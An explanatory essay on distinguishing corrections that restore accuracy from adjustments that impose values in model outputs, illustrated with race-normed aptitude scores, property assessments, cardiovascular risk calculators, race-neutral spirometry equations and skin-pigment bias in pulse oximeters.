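# How to tell corrections that restore accuracy from adjustments that impose values in model outputs

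## What an adjustment can change, and what accuracy means

People who build predictive models and other AI systems often make adjustments, which are deliberate changes to what those systems would otherwise produce. They reweight the data, correct the recorded outcomes, add or drop variables, shift the scores, or move the cut-off at which a score triggers a decision. Some adjustments bring an output closer to the quantity it should report. Others serve a different aim, such as equal treatment of social groups, or replace the quantity with a new one. Auditors and regulators need to distinguish between these kinds of adjustment, and in 2026 a dispute over altered AI outputs brought the question into American law.

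A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Suppose it reads 95% when a blood sample taken at the same moment measures 91%, and the same gap appears in patient after patient. An engineer who lowers the displayed reading by four percentage points makes it more accurate, and anyone who can take and test blood samples can check the correction.

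In the 1980s, US public employment offices used an aptitude test to decide which job seekers to send to employers. They converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other), which erased the average differences between groups. The simplest version of such an adjustment adds *m* to every minority score, where *m* is the amount by which the majority's average exceeds the minority's. The goal of equal referral determined the size of the shift; nobody had found that the test scored Black applicants *m* points too low. A committee reviewed the practice in 1989, and the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* gives an example in which a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both receive a 70. Congress banned the practice in 1991, and the U.S. Code (2011) now forbids employers to "adjust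 the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" employment test results on grounds of race, sex or religion, among others.

### Terms for error and for prediction

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The quantity an output should report, for a stated population and use | The chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, for US adults without known heart disease |
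| Sampling error | Systematic error that arises because the data do not represent the population of use | A lender trains a model on past borrowers, then scores every applicant with it |
| Measurement error | A difference between a recorded value and the thing it should record; "differential" if it varies by group | A credit file leaves out loans that immigrants repaid to informal lenders |
| Reference measurement | A more trusted measurement of the target that does not depend on the model | The blood test, for a fingertip oximeter |
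| Proxy label | A recorded outcome that stands in for the target | Arrest in place of offence, or cost in place of illness |
| Base rate | The share of a group that has the outcome | If 12 of 100 borrowers default, the base rate of default is 12% |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted and observed values | Among 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 have the event |
| Threshold | The predicted value at which a decision changes | A bank lends at a score of 600 and refuses at 599 |

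Statisticians often use "sampling error" to mean only the chance variation between one random sample and the next. Systematic error is the kind that matters here, because a larger sample does not remove it.

### Statistical bias and societal bias

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "biased data". Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, and includes sampling error and measurement error. Societal bias is a gap between the world as it is and the world "as it should and could be".

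Mitchell and colleagues take their running example of the statistical kind from pretrial detention. A model that predicts re-arrest learns from people whom judges released, since the people they detained had no chance to be re-arrested. If judges never released anyone with a certain profile, the data contain no outcomes for that profile. The modeller can extrapolate from other defendants or assume that everyone the judges detained would have offended, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt both approaches.

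For the societal kind, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, use the example of redlining, the American housing policies that kept Black families from buying homes in wealthier neighbourhoods. An accurate survey of family wealth would still show a large racial gap, because the policies produced one. A statistician who shrank that gap in the survey would make it a less accurate record of wealth. If the survey had misrecorded where people lived, that would be a statistical fault, and correcting it would restore the survey's accuracy.

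Statistical and moral complaints about data can overlap. When police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest counts overstate that group's offending, which is a measurement error with an unjust cause. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a perfect measure of crime, which would resolve the statistical complaint. A moral one would remain, since crime rates also reflect social conditions and how the law defines crime.

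An auditor can, at least in principle, settle a disagreement about statistical bias by checking a reference measurement. Settling one about societal bias requires a standard for how the world ought to be. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out that Mitchell and colleagues never define their standard and that only a philosophical account could supply it.

### Six places to intervene

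An adjustment can act at six points between the raw data and the decision. Sample weights set how much each record counts in training. Inputs are the variables the model uses, and labels are the recorded outcomes it learns from. Model terms are the parts of the fitted formula. They can include a race term, which is a variable or coefficient that makes a prediction depend on recorded race. The output is the finished number. The threshold is the cutoff used to turn that number into a decision, so changing it can change the decision but not the number.

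Where an adjustment is made doesn't reveal its purpose, as two changes to inputs show. The first adds property characteristics to the data used to assess homes for tax. US counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed market value, and a later sale provides a reference measurement. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) compared assessments with prices in 26 million sales across 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. Assessors who work from sparse data tend to value every home too close to the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive ones too little. In simulated models, extra property characteristics made assessments more accurate in most cases, and gains in accuracy and in fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness here means a tax bill proportional to value, so a perfectly accurate assessment would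 also be perfectly fair, which may partly explain why the gains coincided so often.

The other change to inputs is deletion. Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool whose developers stopped counting missed court dates after a set period, and credit bureaus drop bankruptcies after seven or ten years. The missed court date still happened, and it may still help predict whether the person will miss another. Removing it reflects a judgment about how long a person's past should count against them.

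The same technique may restore accuracy in one data set and impose a value in another. A common fairness constraint, "equal opportunity", requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. This constraint often imposes a value, but it can also improve accuracy. In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl found that when training data misrepresent one group, such a constraint can produce a classifier that is more accurate on the true population. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the result and gave conditions for it. The most accurate classifier on the true data must itself satisfy the constraint and be robust, and the bias in the data must stay within certain bounds.

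### The possible verdicts

An accuracy-restoring correction brings the output closer to the true value of a target that the developer fixed beforehand, as in the oximeter and extra property data examples. In a value-imposing adjustment, some aim other than closeness to that value determines the direction or size of the change. For example, seventeen US states cap yearly rises in property assessments to protect owners from sudden tax increases, and the cap can keep an assessment below the undisputed market value.

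An adjustment can use evidence and still impose a value. The National Academies committee considered a second way to shift test scores, which adds (1 − *r*²)*m* to each minority score, where *r* is the correlation between the test and job performance and *m* is the gap between the groups' average scores. If *r* is 0.3 and the gap is one standard deviation, the shift is 0.91 of a standard deviation; with a perfect test it would be zero. Validity studies provide *r*, but they don't provide the formula's aim, which is to give equally good workers equal chances of referral.

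A target change replaces the quantity being predicted with another. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) does this openly, replacing the recorded decision with a "desert decision" because past decisions may themselves be unfair. Choosing the new target is a value choice, but estimating it is a technical job that people can do well or badly.

Many real adjustments combine a correction with a value choice. The 2026 US guideline on cholesterol replaced the calculator that doctors use to predict heart attacks and strokes, and it also lowered the predicted risk at which they should recommend treatment. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton) describes the new estimates as more accurate and gives the main threshold as a ten-year risk of 5%; the old one was 7.5%. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*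 (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each change separately, using survey data on 24,199 adults. Using the new calculator with the old threshold would remove about 10.4 million people from the group taking or advised to take statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. Lowering the threshold brings back about 7.4 million, and an auditor who saw only the net loss of 3.0 million would learn almost nothing about either change.

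The calculator may be a correction that restores accuracy, though Diao and colleagues report better calibration only "in some validation cohorts", and its designers also removed race as an input. The threshold needs a different kind of argument. The American Heart Association's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) gives two reasons for the new cut-offs, which start at 3% for patients who might consider treatment. The first is that in trials, the benefits of statins outweighed the harms from about that level of risk. The second, which is unrelated to the accuracy of the risk estimates, is that the number of adults who should consider a statin would stay similar.

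The last verdict is undetermined, and a little arithmetic shows why an auditor can't do without it. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, model label errors in a way that comes down to this:

recorded rate = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *g* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose group A's records are accurate and show that 40% of its members qualify for something, while group B's records show 30%. If B's records are accurate too, B's true rate is 30%. If clerks wrongly marked a quarter of B's qualified members as unqualified and made no other mistake, B's true rate is 40%, because 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Raising B's rate to 40% is a correction in the second case, provided the change reaches the right people, a condition Favier and colleagues stress. In the first case, it imposes equality on a real difference. More data from the same records can't show which case is true, so the auditor needs outside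 evidence, such as a fresh assessment of a sample of B's members.

### Accuracy about what?

All of these verdicts depend on the target. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of the Mercator map projection, which preserves angles but enlarges areas towards the poles, so it is reliable for navigation but not for comparing the sizes of Greenland and Africa. Similarly, an employment office's percentile score of 70 could be perfectly accurate as a statement of where an applicant stood within a group. As a forecast of job performance across groups, it was less accurate than the raw score, and the committee worried that employers would read it as such a forecast.

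Favier and colleagues use "accuracy" even more broadly. They treat fairness as accuracy in a "fair world" that nobody can observe, so the modeller has to specify it. In one version, the outcome is equally common in every group. In another, which they call "We're All Equal", group membership makes no difference between people whose other attributes match. The approach is coherent and the mathematics is useful, but a model that does well by this test is accurate about the world its designer assumed, and calling it "more accurate" without saying so would mislead.

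### Classification is not approval

A value-imposing adjustment can be justified, and people who agree that an adjustment imposes values may still disagree about whether to use it. The committee calculated that if employment offices referred 20% of majority applicants, they would refer about 4% of minority applicants when ranking by raw score and 20% when using the within-group method. The within-group method would lower the correlation between score and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 on less favourable assumptions. The committee thought this loss trivial where employers take one candidate in three and more serious where they choose among ten or twenty, and it recommended that score adjustments of some kind continue. William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of civil rights at the Justice Department, regarded the method as intentional racial discrimination, and Congress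 eventually prohibited it.

A correction can also do harm. After both of the main guideline changes, the share of Black adults taking or advised to take statins falls by a little over 4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for adults overall. Diao and colleagues think the likely cause is the removal of the old race coefficient, which had assigned Black patients a higher risk. Black Americans already die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white Americans, and fewer of them receive the statins that guidelines advise. The study counts recommendations and does not follow patients, so harm is a reasonable fear but has not been shown. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) uses Danks and London's earlier division of bias into moral, legal and statistical kinds, and warns more generally that correcting one kind may leave a system no better ethically.

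Leaving an output alone can also involve a choice. The committee's figures for 91 white and 45 Black carpenters show why raw test scores are not a neutral option. Among those whom supervisors rated as good workers, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters scored below the pass mark. Among those who passed, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters were poor workers. Raw scores look unfair to Black workers in the first comparison and to white workers in the second. The sample is small and supervisors' ratings may be biased, but the committee attributed the first pattern to a general effect of imperfect tests, which wrongly reject a larger share of the good workers in whichever group scores lower. An office that sends out raw scores is giving more weight to the second comparison, even if no one there has thought about it.

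Sometimes people choose to keep a known error. In a 2019 survey, 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation. The others most often explained that they believed their existing methods worked as well or better. Smith and colleagues caution that the survey is not representative, but they cite considerable evidence against that belief.

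## Naming the target first: the case of lung function

A lung test is harder to judge than a home's tax assessment, where everyone agrees what the figure should equal and a sale eventually reveals it. Doctors, employers and insurers all use the same breathing test, but they want to know different things about the person who took it. *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, written by Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023) for the American Thoracic Society, recommended that laboratories stop using race to interpret the results. Whether that change corrected an error depends on what the results should show.

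Before judging any adjustment, an auditor therefore needs the target, the population and the use in writing. "Lung function" is too vague to check. "The air this patient would breathe out in one second without lung disease, for US adults with breathing trouble, to decide who needs a scan" is specific enough, because it tells the auditor what would count as a mistake. Even height has to be specified this way, as Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness*. Shoes don't normally count towards a person's height, but they may matter to someone designing a workspace, and a wheelchair user's sitting height may matter more than their standing height. Writing the target down first also stops people from choosing it afterwards to suit an adjustment they already favour.

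### Three kinds of target

Suppose a man has worked around asbestos for twenty years and now does badly on a breathing test. People might want to know any of the following about him.

| Kind of target | Question about the worker | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | How much air can he breathe out now? | A careful repeat measurement |
| State under a specified change in conditions | How much could he breathe out if he had never worked with asbestos? | His own earlier tests, or a causal comparison with similar men who did other work |
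| Ideal or entitlement | How much should a man of his age be able to breathe out, and what does his employer owe him? | An argument for the standard, then a measurement against it |

A forecast also concerns the present state of things. If a doctor predicts that the man will be in hospital within a year, we can check by the end of that year whether the prediction was right.

Nobody can observe his lungs as they would have been without asbestos, but an auditor can still assess an estimate of them if it specifies which condition changes and which stay the same. For instance, removing the asbestos leaves the effects of a childhood lung infection in place.

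To set an ideal such as "no harmful exposures", someone has to decide which exposures count as harms and how much of each is an ordinary part of life. They can't decide this from lung measurements, even though the ideal can look like just another change in conditions.

### Checking that a measure fits its target

Jacobs and Wallach take their method from the quantitative social sciences, which separate a construct, the idea that someone wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. If the construct is socioeconomic status, for example, the operationalisation might be recording income. Construct validity is the degree to which the numbers capture the idea and are useful for their purpose.

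Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. A measure's results should look plausible (face validity). The measure should cover the whole construct and nothing else (content validity), agree with sound measures of the same construct (convergent validity), and not accidentally track something else (discriminant validity). It should also predict related facts that were not used to construct it (predictive validity) and support what researchers already know about the construct (hypothesis validity). The seventh aspect concerns the effects of using the measure (consequential validity). Income does reasonably well on several of these as a measure of socioeconomic status, but it falls short on content validity because it would rank an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low.

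Two of their warnings matter for lung tests. A measure's agreement with a second measure is reassuring only if the second is sound. And predictive validity mostly shows that a measure is useful, not that it measures what its name suggests.

The framework also separates two kinds of dispute, and the argument over race in lung tests contains both. Researchers who agree on what socioeconomic status means can still disagree about whether income captures it, and evidence will help them resolve that. When people disagree about what a construct such as fairness means, Jacobs and Wallach consider the dispute one about values, and they want people to argue it openly instead of hiding it in mathematics.

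### From a breath to a z-score

In spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records the volume that comes out in the first second, called FEV1, and the total volume, called FVC. Tall people have bigger lungs, and lung function declines with age, so it is hard to tell from the raw volumes alone whether someone is ill. Laboratories compare each volume with the value a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the standard equations also used race.

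Some decisions depend on the measured volume as a percentage of the predicted one. Others depend on a z-score, which expresses how far the patient falls from the prediction relative to the normal spread:

z = [(*V* / *M*)^*L* − 1] / (*L* × *S*)

Here *V* is the measured volume, *M* the predicted median, *S* the spread as a fraction of the median, and *L* a correction for skew. With no skew, *L* is 1 and z is the number of standard deviations above or below the prediction. By convention, the lower limit of normal is the fifth percentile, a z-score of about −1.64, so one healthy person in twenty falls below it.

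Bhakta and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old man, six feet tall, with an FEV1 of 3.50 litres. The equation for white patients predicts 4.50 litres, with a lower limit of normal of 3.56, so his result is 78% of the predicted value and counts as abnormal. The equation for African American patients predicts 3.84 litres, with a lower limit of 2.95, so the same result is 91% of the predicted value and well within the normal range. If the spread is roughly symmetrical, his z-score is about −1.75 by the white equation and −0.63 by the African American one.

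These predictions come from a "reference" population, a term Bhakta and colleagues prefer to "normal". Its members were non-smokers with no known lung disease or symptoms. Some had been born prematurely or had grown up in polluted air, but their lungs still count as healthy for this purpose.

### From four equations to one

The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international network of researchers, published the race-specific equations known as GLI-2012. According to *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the data came from tests of 74,187 people in 33 countries. The developers produced separate predictions for four groups: white (57,395 people), Southeast Asian (8,255), Northeast Asian (4,992) and African American (3,545). They used an average of the four for everyone else.

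The racial groups are crude. Investigators sometimes assigned the same category to everyone at a study site, and all the data for Black people came from the United States.

The replacement, GLI-Global, uses the same records but takes only age, sex and height as inputs. Its developers weighted the records so that the four groups contribute equally, which makes one African American record count about sixteen times as much as one white record. Weighting can also match a sample to a real population, but these weights don't, because no country has a quarter of its people in each of these groups. For that reason, Bhakta and colleagues call GLI-Global a "race composite" and use "race-neutral" only to mean that nobody has to enter a race to use it.

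These two sets of equations have different targets. GLI-2012 describes healthy people of the patient's own age, sex, height and racial category, while GLI-Global describes an evenly weighted blend of the four racial categories. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023), which introduced GLI-Global, reports that the new equations have wider limits of normal, as one would expect from a more varied reference group. Each set can be accurate about its own target, so switching from one to the other is mainly a change of target. It is harder to determine whether the new target is closer to what doctors, employers and courts need.

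### What the average implies about exposures

Black people have 12% to 15% lower lung function on average than white people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. For decades many researchers attributed this to body shape, because they thought Black people had shorter trunks for their height. But in the paper that introduced GLI-Global, sitting height did not explain the differences among 6,984 people in a US health survey. Polluted air, poor nutrition, premature birth and childhood infections all reduce lung function. Several of these are more common among Black people in the United States, but nobody knows how much of the gap they cause.

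Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, worked out what GLI-Global implies about this. They treat each person's measured lung function as an ideal value minus a deficit from harmful social and environmental exposures:

measured value = ideal value − deficit

The gap is the white average minus the other group's average. The share of the gap that exposures explain, φ, is then

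φ = (group's average deficit − white average deficit) / gap

If φ is 1, exposures account for the whole gap, and if it is 0 they account for none of it. An equation that ignores race behaves as if φ had some particular value. For a person of a given age, sex and height, that value is

implied φ = (GLI-Global prediction − group's GLI-2012 prediction) / (white GLI-2012 prediction − group's GLI-2012 prediction)

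The formula measures how far GLI-Global moves a group's expected value towards the white one. Adibi and Sadatsafavi used a national survey of 9,878 US adults from 2007 to 2012 to estimate the φ that best reproduced GLI-Global's z-scores. It was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults. Fitting percentages of the predicted value instead gave 63% and 40%.

They compare these figures with estimates from their earlier study, which attributed 26.3% of the Black–white gap and 6.6% of the Asian–white gap to social and environmental factors. The difference is large enough to affect individual patients. If the six-foot man were Black and the average shares applied to him, his predicted FEV1 would be about 4.25 litres if these factors explained 62% of the gap and 4.01 litres if they explained 26.3%. His result of 3.50 litres would be 82% of the first prediction and 87% of the second.

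The comparison makes overcorrection look likely but doesn't prove it. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which socioeconomic factors explained between 2% and 43% of the Black–white gap in FEV1, so 62% is above that range. But the true share could be higher, because such studies count only the exposures they measure, and many rely on income and education, which are poor guides to what someone breathed as a child. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also say their 62% describes how GLI-Global works and is not an estimate of what exposures do to lungs. Their data are American and more than a decade old.

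A stronger reason for doubt comes from rearranging the formula:

implied φ = 1 − (white GLI-2012 prediction − GLI-Global prediction) / gap

For people of the same age, sex and height, the difference in brackets is the same whatever their race. A group with a larger gap therefore gets a larger implied share, regardless of what caused the gap. The averaging also lowers the expected value for white patients, from 4.50 litres to about 4.25 in the example, and harmful exposures could not justify that reduction.

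Suppose the target is the lung function that Black adults would have with white adults' average exposures. GLI-Global moves predictions towards that target if exposures explain any of the gap between the two groups, and may come close to it by chance. But the size of the change comes from a decision to represent four groups equally, so GLI-Global is a value-imposing adjustment when used to estimate this target.

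### No healthy value to check in a sick patient

For most patients, an auditor cannot settle the matter by comparing the prediction with the true value, which cannot be observed. A reference equation predicts what someone's lungs would do if they were healthy, and doctors mainly use it on people who are ill or may be.

Developers used to test their equations on healthy volunteers. That test works for GLI-2012, which is meant to predict the average lung function of healthy people in each racial or ethnic group. It can't show that GLI-Global is right, because GLI-Global by design overestimates lung function for healthy Black people on average and underestimates it for healthy white people.

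Researchers have therefore tested the equations against later events such as illness and death. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* describes growing evidence that GLI-Global predicts breathlessness, walking distance, quality of life and mortality at least as well as race-specific equations do. Bhakta and colleagues cite several such results as a reason for the change. In US data, Black and white people with the same percentage of predicted lung function had more similar survival when researchers calculated that percentage with one equation for everyone.

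Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this kind of evidence with an obviously wrong equation, which predicts the same healthy FEV1 for everyone, whether a small woman of 80 or a tall man of 25. Among survey participants who had smoked or had respiratory symptoms or diagnoses, they measured how well the z-scores from this and other equations separated those who died from those who survived. A score of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect.

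| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 20 years | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.788 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The absurd equation is by far the best at predicting death, probably because its scores partly measure age. Old people have low lung volumes and are more likely to die. A proper reference equation removes the effect of age so that doctors can see disease, but the absurd one leaves it in. It is barely better than the other equations at predicting breathlessness and wheezing.

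Race can mislead in the same way. Black Americans die younger on average for many reasons, and a score that keeps the racial gap in lung volume will reflect some of that difference even if lungs have nothing to do with it. Bhakta and colleagues concede that lung disease is not a major cause of the racial gap in mortality, and that the better fit with survival therefore "may be coincidental and not causal".

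In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, these studies show predictive validity. They are good evidence if the target is a patient's risk of death, but much weaker evidence if it is how the patient's lungs would work without disease.

### Why the society dropped race

Bhakta and colleagues give three main reasons for the recommendation, and each suits a different target. The first is that race is a social category with shifting definitions, and that using it in a medical test may encourage the false belief that races differ innately. Discouraging that belief is a separate aim from accuracy, although vague categories can also make predictions worse. The second is that race-specific equations treat the effects of racism and pollution as normal, which may delay diagnosis and treatment for Black patients. This argument compares patients' lungs with how they would be in better conditions. The third is the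 evidence on how well the equations predict survival and symptoms.

The society's 2021 workshop ended without agreement. After five more studies appeared, 30 of the 33 participants supported the change. One of the other three thought it harmful not to compare patients with people of their own group, and believed that body proportions differ by ancestry. Another agreed with dropping the race-specific equations but objected that GLI-Global was itself built using race. The third worried about losing precision.

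Bhakta and colleagues also say that GLI-Global does not represent ideal lung health, because the people in its data had harmful exposures too. So anyone who defends the equation as showing what Black patients' lungs would be like without injustice claims more for it than the society did.

The workshop did not include patients, and later surveys suggest that many people outside medicine see the matter differently. Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries, recruiting roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. About 75% were comfortable with race as an input to medical calculators, rising to 88% if their doctor explained the reason. Only 47% were comfortable with postcode, which developers sometimes use as a substitute. For lung tests, 40% preferred GLI-2012 and 28% preferred GLI-Global. Depending on the calculator, between 22% and 43% of respondents did not see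 themselves in the racial categories that existing race-specific tools offer.

Specialists lean the other way. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 66 US lung doctors surveyed recommended race-neutral equations and 9% recommended race-specific ones. Only 29% of those invited replied, and nearly all of them worked in academic medicine. Opinion of either sort can help decide which target and inputs people will accept, but it can't show which equation is more accurate.

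### What the change does to people

National projections suggest that GLI-Global may change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing, out of the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete a good test. One common category, in which lung volumes are low but the airways are not obstructed, would grow by 141% among Black people and shrink by 69% among white people. About 754,000 more Black adults would fail the lung standard for firefighters and 1.27 million white adults would newly pass it, though most of them will never apply for the job. Annual disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

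Yet the two sets of equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and death. This is possible because the usual measure of predictive accuracy averages over every possible cut-off, while a firefighter's medical exam or a disability scale uses only a few. At the lower limit of normal, GLI-Global flagged more Black patients who later had bad outcomes, and also more who did not. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

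### Care, hiring and compensation

Even within medicine, the same shift can help one patient and hinder another. Bhakta and colleagues give examples for a 60-year-old man who is 176 centimetres tall. If he has scarred lungs and an FVC of 1.6 litres, the Black equation puts him at 42% of his predicted value. An averaged equation puts him at 38%, below the 40% mark at which doctors should refer him for a possible transplant. If he instead has lung cancer and an FEV1 of 1.1 litres, and a surgeon plans to remove part of a lung, his expected capacity after the operation is 31% by the Black equation and 28% by the averaged one. The lower figure means he needs an exercise test before surgery.

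A doctor who suspects disease wants to know how the patient's lungs would work without it, but one who wants a prognosis may not need a comparison with healthy lungs. Bhakta and colleagues describe a measure that divides a patient's FEV1 by a fixed low volume for their sex, without adjusting for age, height or race. It predicted death better than z-scores did, though the populations studied were not very diverse. Doctors can't use it to judge whether a result is unusual for that patient.

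In hiring, the target should be whether a person can do the job safely now. Race adjustment was introduced in this field partly to protect Black workers. In 1978, US rules for workers exposed to cotton dust proposed a 15% adjustment for Black workers to avoid "fostering discrimination in hiring practices", although other data cited in the rules suggested 8%. Z-scores from race-specific equations have the same average in every group, so fewer Black applicants fail. GLI-Global scores keep part of the gap between groups. In general, no score can both be unrelated to race and indicate the same risk for people of every race.

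Bhakta and colleagues say it is uncertain whether lower average lung volumes put Black workers at greater risk on the job. If they don't, a cut-off that excludes more Black applicants serves no safety purpose. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) discusses a relevant 1974 study of 244 male asbestos workers. Black and white men in the study needed the same breathing capacity to reach a given level of exercise, which suggests that a test of fitness for work needs no race adjustment. The study also found lower average volumes in healthy Black men, which supported a race adjustment for a different target, the lung volume expected in a healthy man. Its 13.2% correction for race helped make such adjustments standard.

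Compensation involves at least two targets. A disability scheme may need to measure only how much a person can do now, whatever the cause, and the US Social Security Administration uses a single standard for everyone. Khazanchi and colleagues doubt that spirometry is much use even for measuring this. In early studies, exercise capacity estimated from FEV1 differed from measured capacity by as much as 150%. Most US states still rely on American Medical Association guides that grade lung impairment mainly by tests such as spirometry. The guides' editors agreed in 2024 to adopt GLI-Global, but a year later the change had not yet appeared in print, and some federal programmes still required race-based equations.

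A claim against an employer, by contrast, depends on what the worker's lungs would have been like without the exposure at work. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning argued in a Baltimore court that Black workers could not join an asbestos lawsuit because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. Judge Joseph Kaplan rejected the argument in 1999, reversing his earlier guidance.

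If the target was how well each man's lungs would have worked without asbestos, with everything else in his life unchanged, a race-specific average might have been the better estimate for a worker with no earlier test. But using it would also have let the company benefit from any earlier harm that had lowered the average. A court can reject that result as unjust, and should then say that this is its reason. Bhakta and colleagues recommend testing workers before their exposure begins, which would give the court each man's own starting point, so it would rely much less on any group average.

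## Testing a correction against a reference measurement: pulse oximetry

The fingertip oximeter is an easier case than the breathing test because a laboratory can measure the oxygen in anyone's blood, while nobody can observe how a sick patient's lungs would work in health. The oximeter's target is arterial oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. The reference measurement comes from a sample of arterial blood analysed by a machine called a co-oximeter. Hardly anyone disputes the choice of target or reference measurement. People still disagree about how much skin pigment distorts the readings and what to do about it, partly because a correction can be right for a group on average but wrong for every individual in it.

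### How light becomes a reading

An oximeter sends red and infrared light through the fingertip, typically at wavelengths of about 660 and 940 nanometres. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red and more of the infrared than haemoglobin that doesn't. Skin and other tissue absorb light as well. But each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, so the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse comes mostly from the arteries, a principle that *Development and characterization of silicone-based tissue phantoms for pulse oximeter performance testing* sets out. The device compares the pulsing part of the signal with the steady part at each wavelength:

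R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

A low R means plenty of oxygen. Manufacturers convert R into a percentage with a calibration curve, which they make by lowering volunteers' blood oxygen in a laboratory and testing their blood as it falls.

With light of a single wavelength, pigment would cancel out of R, because melanin would dim the pulsing and steady parts of the light in the same proportion. But the diodes in ordinary oximeters emit a spread of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* concludes that single-wavelength light would greatly reduce the errors. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the red signal respond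 less to changes in oxygen. A reading that responds too little will stay too high as a patient's oxygen falls.

Pigment may also make readings noisier. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, point out that darker skin lets less red light through, and a weaker signal gives a less certain estimate. Subtracting a fixed number can remove a constant error but not noise.

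### Comparisons by race

Researchers had reported racial differences in oximeter errors by 1990. The subject drew wide attention in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken from the same patients within ten minutes of each other. The records covered 1,609 patients receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital between January and July 2020, and 8,392 intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The team counted cases of hidden hypoxaemia, defined as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%.

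| Records | Hidden hypoxaemia, Black patients | Hidden hypoxaemia, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospital, 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749 readings) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 17.0% (160 of 939 readings) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed the Michigan figures.

Patwari and colleagues then analyzed 218,000 pairs from the database behind the second row. Readings averaged 2.6 points too high for Black patients and 1.6 for white patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients, with 8.1% of their readings off by more than ten points, compared with 4.9% for white patients.

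These comparisons have two weaknesses as tests of the device. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out that Sjoding and colleagues, and nearly everyone after them, pooled oximeters from different manufacturers, so nobody can tell which models were inaccurate. Hospital records also give a patient's race, which is a poor guide to skin colour. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* used a colour scale to grade the skin of 579 patients and found wide variation within every racial category. It found no clinically significant link between the colour grade and the size of the error, although a coarse scale could hide a small effect.

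### Studies that measured pigment

Newer studies measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the light a surface reflects. Researchers summarise the result as the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan[(*L* − 50) / *b*]

Here *L* is lightness and *b* is yellowness. Very light skin has an angle above 55 degrees and dark skin an angle below −30.

The largest of these studies, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), tested five cheap oximeters that England's National Health Service had given to covid patients to use at home. It collected 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 intensive care patients. At the same true saturation, the devices read between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher on a typical dark-skinned patient than on a typical light-skinned one.

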